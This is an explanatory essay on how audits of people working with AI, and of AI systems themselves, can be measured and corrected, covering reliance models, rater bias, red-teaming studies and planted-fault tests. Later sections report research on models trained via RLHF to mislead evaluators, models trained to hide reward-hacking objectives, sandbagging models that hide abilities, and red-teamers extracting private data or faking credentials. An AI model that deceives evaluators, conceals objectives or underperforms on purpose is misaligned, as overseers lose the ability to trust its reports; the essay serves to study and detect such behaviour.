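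Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people. Their project page reports that, on average, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. Solo and collaborative ability turned out to be distinct, and a later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), gives the evidence. It compares statistical models by their expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers it wasn't fitted to. The model with two abilities scored 50.9 higher than the alternative, about five times the standard error.

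The least able people got the largest boost from the AI, but they weren't necessarily the best at using it, because the size of a boost depends on the scale used to measure it. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises one person from 20% to 65% and another from 80% to 97%. In the model, both benefit equally, although the first gains 45 percentage points and the second 17.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with better theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Rosas add that the AI gave no benefit to people whose theory of mind was zero. The estimate for that group is −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so it is also consistent with a substantial benefit or harm.

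People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The estimated effect was 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01), which would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 69% if the effect is in log-odds. Riedl and Rosas treat this as evidence of synergy, meaning information that neither the person nor the AI supplies separately. They argue that it counts even if the AI merely reminds people of something they already knew. An auditor may want a narrower definition, because these people had already tried the questions alone and some might have done better on a second attempt without AI. A comparison group that retried the questions without AI could be used to estimate how many.

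Each person's κ is also specific to the AI they worked with. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that with only one AI partner, the data can't identify an effect of the AI adapting to the person. For the same reason, an auditor would have to see someone use several AI systems to tell whether she is good with AI in general or just with GPT-4o.

Putting the AI systems on the same ability scale as people may give unreliable estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differ from data from human tests. An exam may have thousands of candidates, whereas an audit might include only a handful of models, several of them closely related.

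### Reliance when nobody recorded the first judgment

Many tools show their advice together with the case, so the user's first judgment never enters the record. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, developed a model that infers reliance anyway, by using how the same people answer without an AI. The basic idea takes one equation. Let *p* be the chance that a person would choose the AI's answer without seeing it, and *q* the chance that they choose it when they do see it. If they follow the AI in a fraction *r* of disagreements,

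$$q = p + r(1-p) \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

If a person would agree with the AI 60% of the time without seeing its answer, and agrees 80% of the time after seeing it, reliance is the increase in agreement divided by the largest possible increase, 0.20/0.40, or 50%. The same calculation gave the 19% estimate for the judge in Dane County. The full model also lets reliance vary with how confident the person and the AI are.

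Tejeda and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people identified objects in noisy images. In one, the AI's answer appeared with the image. In the other, people answered before seeing it, so the researchers could observe how often they changed their answers. The reliance the model inferred closely tracked what people did.

The equation assumes that seeing the advice doesn't change how people examine the case. If people look less carefully when an answer is already on the screen, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose the person above gets careless, so that her own judgment would match the AI's only 50% of the time, but her final answers still match it 80% of the time. Her true reliance is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, but the auditor would still estimate 50% and wouldn't notice that she had become less careful. The equation also assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with,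 but endoscopists in the colorectal study did so 418 times.

Reliance doesn't show why people follow the AI, so the auditor can also measure what they believe about it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. Participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, but another person only 0.8 points above. The researchers analysed these estimates with an item response model, so the "ability" it measures is the ability people think the AI has.

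Feedback changed people's estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, people rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than accurate human partners, although the researchers had chosen AI systems that performed about as well as the human partners. The AI systems were early ones, so the gap may have changed. The method is still useful because it can help distinguish people who follow bad advice because they overrate the AI from people who rate it correctly but don't check its answers. The two groups probably need different help.

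### Too little trust, or trust in the wrong cases?

People can follow an AI at the right overall rate but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

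In a hypothetical example, a radiologist's first judgment differs from the AI's on 100 scans. The AI is right about 54 of the 60 clear scans and 10 of the 40 blurry ones. The radiologist follows the AI on 20 scans of each kind, chosen roughly at random.

| How the radiologist settles the 100 disagreements | Times she follows the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 36 |
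| Always follows the AI | 100 | 64 |
| Follows it on every clear scan and no blurry ones | 60 | 84 |
| Follows it on 40 clear scans only | 40 | 68 |
| What she actually does | 40 | 42 |

The ideal decision-maker would get 84 right, but only 68 if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the radiologist does. She therefore loses 16 right answers by relying on the AI too little, and another 26 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Encouraging her to trust the AI more could recover some of the 16, but not the 26. Perhaps she feels unsure when a scan is blurry and turns to the AI, which is least reliable on blurry scans.

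The auditor needs to know the right answers and everything relevant that the radiologist could see. If she also had the patient's history and the auditor didn't, the true ideal might be higher than 84, and the calculation would understate her losses. If the blurriness was in the file but not visible on her screen, the auditor would blame her for ignoring something she couldn't have known. An "ideal" rule fitted to a small number of cases will also partly fit chance patterns in those cases and set too high a standard.

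### How radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own

Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people use an AI's advice. They showed radiologists predictions from an AI, published in 2019, that gave a probability for each condition. Optimally combining these predictions with a radiologist's own assessments would have produced an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Seeing the predictions reduced the difference between them and the radiologists' assessments by 18%, but the radiologists did no better on average. Access to clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

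The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers started from Bayes' rule, which adds evidence together in log-odds, and allowed people to give each part the wrong weight:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = b \times E + d \times \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p*-before and *p*-after are the radiologist's probabilities without and with the AI. *E* is the strength of the AI's evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows.

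In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI much too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated its evidence as if it were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

These two errors can have opposite effects. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. With the estimated weights, she revises her probability to 30%. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the correct probability is 50%, so she has moved too little. But if the AI's prediction is based only on a shadow she has already taken into account, it adds no new evidence, so the correct probability is still 20% and she has moved too far.

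The theory predicts whether the AI will help or harm in a given case. The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by this prediction and checked how the average error changed. Error is the distance between a radiologist's probability and a standard set by five experts.

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in error | Change according to the fitted model |
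|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, so large effects in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. The fitted model predicts the directions of these effects correctly but not their sizes. Where the AI helped, the observed improvement was about five times as large as the model implies.

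The estimates come from 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without the AI. To calculate what the AI added to a radiologist's own knowledge, the researchers represented that knowledge by the probabilities she gave for all the conditions when she worked without the AI. They assumed that these probabilities captured everything her reading had in common with the AI's, beyond the true diagnosis. The assumption fails if she noticed something that the AI also detects but that didn't affect her stated probabilities.

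The estimate of *b* also depends on the choice of model. In a version where radiologists fully account for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, *b* is 0.53 instead of 0.26, so an auditor who used it would conclude that radiologists gave the AI about twice as much weight. That version fits the data significantly worse, but the researchers had not registered their estimation method in advance. In all the versions they compared, radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own judgment.

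The experiment's main results would stand even if the account of belief updating were entirely wrong, because the researchers randomized the order in which radiologists worked with and without the AI, or checked separately that order made no difference. But the explanation would fail, and so would any training advice based on it. A hospital that believed automation neglect was the only problem would teach radiologists to trust the AI more, which could make them overreact even more when it repeats what they have already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates, in theory, the new information an AI provides from the distortion in how people use it.

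### Does the person know anything the algorithm doesn't?

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether people contribute any information, and can do without a full model of their reasoning. The emergency physicians were less accurate than the risk score at most cut-offs, but they could talk to their patients. A physician might learn, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score doesn't include.

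Alur and colleagues devised a test for this. Let *X* be the information available to the algorithm, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the person's prediction. If the person adds nothing, then

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that among patients with the same *X*, the person's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. The test has three steps:

1. Pair up patients who look the same to the algorithm.
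2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' decisions about the two patients, and count the mistakes that result. Repeat this for all pairs many times.
3. Compare these counts with the number of mistakes the physicians really made. If they made fewer mistakes than almost all of the shuffled versions, they knew something that the algorithm didn't.

The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have changed nothing in most cases, usually because the physicians had admitted both patients. It would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly. This comparison does not require the physicians to be more accurate than the score.

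The test shows that the physicians had extra information but not how useful it was, since only 44 pairs in 1,000 revealed any. That information was also extra only relative to those nine inputs. A newer system that reads the whole patient record might have information about the blood thinners too. With so many inputs, no two patients would be identical, and the test would have few pairs to compare. Alur and colleagues suggest using the algorithm's prediction as *X* instead, so that the auditor pairs patients with the same predicted risk.

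A more serious problem arises if the decision affects the outcome. Suppose two identical patients have bleeding that would stop by itself. A physician admits one, who then gets treatment that counts as an urgent intervention, and sends the other home, who recovers. Both decisions look correct in the record, even if the physician chose at random. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on treatment, and that they could see whether discharged patients came back. Both facts reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

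### What if ability changes with the AI?

Most of these models treat a person's ability as fixed while the auditor measures it. If using the AI changes that ability, the estimate of how much the AI helps can change even when the team's results don't. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with an AI. After a year, she is right only 64% of the time alone and still 80% with the AI. If the auditor measures her unaided accuracy again, the AI's estimated benefit grows from 10 points to 16. In the item response model, her κ is the same but her θ has fallen, which makes her look better at collaborating. If the auditor keeps using last year's 70%, the estimated benefit stays at 10 points and the auditor misses her loss of skill.

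*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that estimates the change directly. Some participants could use an AI in the second of three phases. The model infers each person's initial ability from their accuracy and speed in the first phase, and then estimates a change in ability, δ, which can be positive or negative. In outline,

$$\theta_{\text{after}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \delta \qquad \delta = \alpha_0 + \alpha_{\text{solo}} \times \text{solo share} + \alpha_\theta \times \theta_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

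where the solo share is the fraction of the second phase that the person spent reasoning before using the AI or without it. The coefficient on the solo share measures how strongly independent reasoning goes with improvement among people of the same initial ability.

This association may not be causal, because people who choose to think for themselves may be more interested in the puzzles and might have improved more anyway. To address this, an experimenter could randomly assign how long participants must work before the AI becomes available. Using speed as a sign of ability is also risky, because someone used to quick answers from an AI may rush.

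Changes in ability can also distort estimates of reliance. The person in the earlier example agreed with the AI 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time when she saw its answer, which put her reliance at 50%. If she learns from the AI until she would agree with it 70% of the time unaided, and still agrees 80% of the time when she sees its answer, her reliance falls to 33%. An auditor who used the old 60% would still estimate it at 50% and report that it had not changed.

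## How do auditors' expectations shape their findings?

Auditors bring their own expectations to a test, a problem social scientists faced long before anyone audited software. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, trace AI audits back to the 1940s, when activists began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. Researchers developed these visits into the audit study. Pairs of testers who are alike except for race, sex or ethnicity apply for the same jobs or homes, and researchers compare how often each succeeds.

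In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised a prominent series of these studies by the Urban Institute, a US research organisation. According to Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, they objected in part that the testers' training had covered "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". Testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally act in ways that help produce it. For example, a Black tester who expects a rejection might be guarded in the interview, and the employer might then reject him for seeming unfriendly.

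Researchers responded with correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious written applications instead of testers, so a tester's manner can't affect the result. Head and Metaxa describe a well-known example in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and varied the names on the CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

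Employers may still make assumptions about whatever the CV leaves out. Neumark points out that US law doesn't allow them to base such assumptions on race or sex, so the result counts as discrimination whether it comes from prejudice or guesswork.

### Identical applications can still mislead

Heckman and Siegelman made a second criticism, which also applies to written applications. Suppose an employer interviews anyone who seems likely to meet a certain standard. Let *x* be how far a CV is above or below that standard, and let σ be the spread of everything relevant that the CV doesn't show. Let γ be any penalty the employer applies because of race, so it is zero for white applicants and negative for Black applicants if the employer discriminates. If the unseen qualities follow a bell curve with the same average in both groups, then

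$$P(\text{interview}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x + \gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose the employer applies no penalty to anyone, but unseen qualities vary twice as much among white applicants (σ = 2) as among Black applicants (σ = 1).

| Chance of an interview | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak CV (*x* = −1) | 31% | 16% |
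| Strong CV (*x* = +1) | 69% | 84% |

If unseen qualities vary more among white applicants than Black applicants, more white applicants will have the unusually good qualities that a weak applicant needs to meet the standard, but more will also have the unusually bad ones that make a strong applicant fall short. Researchers who sent only weak CVs would therefore report discrimination against Black applicants, while those who sent only strong CVs would report discrimination against white applicants.

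Neumark solves this by sending CVs of different quality and measuring how strongly each group's results respond. In the example, the stronger CV moves (*x* + γ)/σ from −0.5 to 0.5 for white applicants and from −1 to 1 for Black applicants. The same improvement has twice the effect for Black applicants, so their σ must be half as large. Multiplying each group's figure by its σ gives −1 for the weaker CV in both groups, so the penalty is zero.

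This correction works only if a qualification improves the employer's opinion of both groups equally. It would fail if, for example, an employer valued a degree less when a Black applicant held it. Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications, since each should imply the same ratio between the two spreads. When the correction was later applied to ten studies with suitable data, the evidence of discrimination in housing held up, but the evidence in hiring was less robust.

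An auditor who sends a language model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name is running a correspondence study. The results could mislead if the model applies a cut-off and its scores vary more for one group, so it makes sense to test CVs of several qualities. Written prompts prevent the tester's manner from affecting the results, but the auditor still decides what to ask and whether the reply counts as a failure.

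### Who finds which failures?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and what people find depends on what they think to try. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students at a US university to red-team a simulated shopping assistant, and later sorted their attempts by strategy. Without AI help, the average student tried 2.5 strategies in 12 minutes. Only two of the 71 tried to get the assistant to reveal private information, and only two claimed professional credentials to get around its restrictions.

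A company that picked ten of these students at random for an audit would have had a 74% chance of missing both students who tried to extract private information. It would then have reported no privacy failures, however much the assistant would have revealed if asked.

Auditors' findings depend on their backgrounds as well as their skill. Park and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people's experiences, identities and expectations affected which harms they looked for and recognised. When young people audited generative AI, for instance, race and gender biases were among those they identified most often. This is a reason to recruit auditors with varied backgrounds, but it also means that the harms an audit reports depend partly on who carried it out.

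Everyday users can find failures that a planned test would miss. Head and Metaxa describe TikTok users who tried a filter that turned photos into manga drawings. Some noticed that it had added a person to an empty hallway. An auditor testing hypotheses about race and gender would have had little reason to try the filter on an empty hallway.

A hypothesis can also influence when an auditor stops looking. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues wanted to find as many biases as they could in ordinary decisions. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters per group, and choose between two actions in situations such as caring for a feverish child. If the groups' choices didn't differ significantly, the system could write a new scenario for the same activity, up to three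 times. They collected 506 cases of bias from 804 combinations of activity and demographic category.

This procedure would find some cases by chance. With four tries at a 5% threshold, a model that treated every group alike could produce a case in up to 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the combinations, or about 150, but the researchers found far more. When they repeated 306 of the cases with two other models, the groups came out in the same relative order more than 92% of the time. Most of the cases therefore probably reflect real patterns in how models portray people. But as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, the total doesn't measure how common such bias is, because they kept searching until they found it.

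### What do raters reward?

An answer's style can also sway auditors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers, and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, reported that longer and more heavily formatted answers tended to win. Several models changed rank once the operators adjusted for length and formatting.

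Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to produce answers that people rate highly, which can make these weaknesses a bigger problem. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

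Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers in both cases. If they accept 40% of its wrong answers before training and 64% after, its approval rate rises from 60% to 72%. An auditor who measured only approval would report an improvement.

The models in that experiment are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. But the underlying weakness seems to persist. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Critical or Compliant?*, as finding that confident phrasing can make people check less carefully and miss more errors.

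Raters may also overlook a failure because it matches what they already believe. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 US adults pairs of their cases and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review. On pairs repeated to measure agreement, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement would be about that high if people split 62% to 38% on each pair. Pooling the votes still revealed some shared priorities, with 70 cases clearly higher or lower priority than average, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

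Participants' explanations show how expectations affected their choices. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI made women seem scared, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Participants treated a difference as realistic in 28 of the 451 explanations the researchers analysed, and they tended to give those cases lower priority. Some participants rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype, such as male characters contacting caregivers more often than female ones.

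The votes are useful for learning what worries people, but an auditor who investigated only the top-ranked cases could miss the stereotypes that most people share. In another case, all 20 non-binary characters chose to make their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and participants ranked the case 276th out of 306. The low stakes probably contributed to the low ranking, although cases about gender identity ranked lower in general.

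### Auditing with AI help

Park and colleagues studied what happens when auditors get help from AI. Each of the 71 students audited the shopping assistant in two 12-minute sessions, one alone and one with three AI tools. Most of the students had no experience of red-teaming. One tool suggested attacks. After each conversation, another flagged possible failures and rated their severity, and the third drafted a report. Students could edit or ignore anything the tools produced. About half the students had the tools in the first session, and the rest had them in the second.

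| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled, but only 30 students did better with the tools. Six did worse, and the other 35 recorded no successes in either session.

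The suggestions helped people who were short of ideas. Of the 71 students, 33 used only suggested attacks, 17 mixed them with their own and 21 used none. Twenty-four said the tool had led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined. As a group, though, the students had already tried every strategy on the researchers' list without AI help. The tool led more students to try the rarer strategies, so at least four tried each one.

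The AI's suggestions could also narrow what auditors look for. Six students described what amounts to anchoring. One said that after using a few of the AI's prompts, they began writing their own in a similar style. Another wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. This may matter little in a 12-minute session, but if thousands of auditors take suggestions from the same tool, they could all miss the same failures. Park and colleagues leave this question to future research.

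Students relied most heavily on AI when writing up their findings. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. The second tool flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts. Students recorded the same type of failure as the tool in 96% of those attempts and gave the same severity rating in 81%. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports written with AI.

But students didn't accept everything the tool implied. They counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, which leaves at least 224 that the tool flagged but they did not count. The assistant's failure rate was 89% by the tool's flags but 16% by the students' verdicts. The students seem to have copied the tool's labels much more readily than they accepted its conclusion. Anyone who uses such records needs to know which of these judgments people made themselves.

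### What does a higher success rate say about the model?

The higher success rate could mean that the auditors made better attacks, that they became more willing to call a response a failure, or both. It doesn't mean that the shopping assistant had become less safe, because the assistant was the same in both sessions. The auditors themselves decided what counted as a success in this study, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may have influenced their judgment.

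A change in judgment alone could explain the result. Suppose 5% of responses were real failures in both sessions. If the students identified nearly all of these without AI and marked almost no acceptable responses as failures, they would record an attack success rate of just under 5%. If the AI tools then led them to mark one in eight acceptable responses as failures, the rate would rise to about 17%, even though the attacks were no better.

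In the session with AI help, attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the session without it. The students may have learned from the AI's suggestions. But the flagging tool also assessed these conversations, which may have led students to judge the responses more harshly. Suggested attacks succeeded more often, at 19.1%, but the difference from 12.9% was not statistically significant. Students also chose whether to use the suggestions, so the two sets of attacks may have come from people with different levels of skill.

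Park and colleagues propose having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from. If the experts also found more failures in the sessions with AI help, the attacks really were better. This would require people who know the subject, or at least a different judge from the one in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the study's shopping assistant and all three tools, and a model that misses the danger in its own recommendation may also miss it when checking a transcript.

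Even a reliable success rate would apply only to the kind of attack tested, just as a failure rate from everyday use depends on the mix of users. An auditor comparing two chatbots should therefore send both the same attacks and have the same people judge the replies.

A specific failure is easier to interpret than a failure rate. If an assistant recommends a dangerous supplement and does so again when someone repeats the conversation, the auditor has learned something about the assistant, regardless of who thought of the question. Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. The evaluators wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix to check whether the attack still worked. They also wanted to know how up to date the attack tool was, since a fall in failures could mean that the model had improved or that the attacks were outdated.

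### Who catches the AI's mistakes?

Accepting the tools' work took the students less effort than correcting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

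Each worker checked ten figures. The researchers made the first three either all correct or all incorrect to test whether a good or bad first impression would last. They scored the other seven, four of which were wrong. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Half of the workers could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Workers who had to supply corrections flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and about the same in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The paper's abstract presents the reduced flagging as a harmful shortcut, but the extra effort seems to have made workers more reluctant to flag figures without making them less accurate overall. That reluctance could still harm a safety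 audit, where missing a failure is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

Neither first impressions nor the bonus made a clear difference. Workers who began with three wrong figures were about as accurate afterwards as those who began with three right ones. This is some evidence that a few early results won't determine how an auditor judges the rest, at least in a short task with clear rules.

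The workers' existing attitudes to AI did matter. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference, but the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They suggest that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, might miss errors when they evaluate systems. The experiment didn't test any AI researchers, but the possibility is a good reason to include some sceptics in an audit team.

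In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who extracted emissions figures with AI suggestions caught 82% of copying slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so these rates partly reflect how hard those tables were. The study also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed overall. If an AI made equal numbers of copying slips and rule errors, and people caught them at these rates, 73% of the errors they reported would be copying slips. The developer might then fix the copying and leave the AI's misunderstanding of the rules in place.

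## How can auditors' errors be measured and corrected?

An auditor who knows how often she misses failures and raises false alarms can correct her results for both. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that auditors flag, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that they pass. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are failures, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 answers, she flags on average 35 of the 50 failures and 47.5 of the 950 acceptable answers. She therefore reports a failure rate of 8.25% instead of 5%, and more than half of the answers she flags are acceptable.

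If π is the true failure rate and *o* the observed one, then

$$o = \pi \times \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec})$$

Collecting the terms with π and solving for it gives

$$\pi = \frac{o + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.0825 − 0.05)/0.65, or 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models.

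The formula corrects the rate but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. Its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's *J*. An auditor with a *J* of zero flags acceptable outputs as often as failures, so her flags contain no information about the failure rate. When *J* is close to zero, the formula divides by a very small number and magnifies any chance variation. Here are two auditors who each check 400 outputs from a system with a true failure rate of 5%:

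| Sensitivity | Specificity | *J* | Expected observed rate | Corrected rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.65 | 8.25% | 5% ± 4 points |
| 30% | 80% | 0.10 | 20.5% | 5% ± 40 points |

Even these margins assume that both error rates are known exactly. If the first auditor's specificity is 93% rather than the assumed 95%, she will observe a failure rate of 10.15%, and the correction will give 7.9% instead of the true 5%. The same 2-point mistake about her sensitivity would change the answer by less than 0.2 points. Specificity matters much more when failures are rare because most outputs are then acceptable.

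The corrected rate can also be negative, if the auditor flags fewer outputs than her assumed false alarms alone would produce. In the catalogue study, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but a zero produced this way is weak evidence that a system has no failures. The formula also can't recover failures when a judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

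Comparing two models is riskier still, because an auditor may be better at spotting one model's failures than the other's. Suppose model A fails 5% of the time and model B 8%, but B sounds more confident, so the auditor's sensitivity is 70% for A and only 40% for B. Her specificity is 95% for both. She would record failure rates of 8.25% for A and 7.8% for B. If she corrected both using her sensitivity for A, she would get 5% for A and 4.3% for B. B would still look better, and its apparent lead would have grown from 0.45 to 0.7 percentage points.

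*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting two models' scores with shared error rates made the comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's *J*, which measures how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

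### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure an auditor's error rates is to mix examples already known to be faulty or acceptable into her ordinary work without telling her which they are. The share of these faulty examples she flags is her sensitivity, and the share of the acceptable ones she passes is her specificity.

The acceptable examples are easy to neglect. With 100 of them, an estimated specificity of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is enough to move the corrected rate in the first example by about 3 points. Reducing that standard error to half a point would take 1,900 acceptable examples.

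Researchers have also planted faults in whole models. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. That result is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The teams had no harmless model to accuse wrongly, so the exercise provides no estimate of specificity.

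In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities during tests, and the other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours investigating. It identified one of the two models hiding their abilities but wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that they can't estimate error rates from so few models and only one investigating team. But the false accusations show why a test of auditors needs harmless cases as well as planted faults.

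In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It found the behaviour 51% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The rate was only 22% in models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. How often an auditor finds a planted fault therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained.

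Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model, which may make its effects easier to find than a problem that emerged across the whole model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs was effective at uncovering planted facts, because the training documents often described those facts as surprising. Taylor and colleagues suggest that planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones, since a model trained directly to underperform need not reveal its plan in written reasoning.

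If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, the corrected failure rate will be too low. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of planted faults but only 70% of natural ones. If the observed failure rate is 8.25%, the formula gives a corrected rate of 3.8%, although the true rate is 5%. Planting varied faults helps, because people may be better at catching some kinds than others. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people caught most copying slips but few errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot, so a test with only copying slips would have overstated their ability to catch errors.

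### Blinding

Auditors must not be able to recognise the planted examples, or they will take more care with them. It also helps to hide which model produced an output, what results the researchers expect and what other auditors decided.

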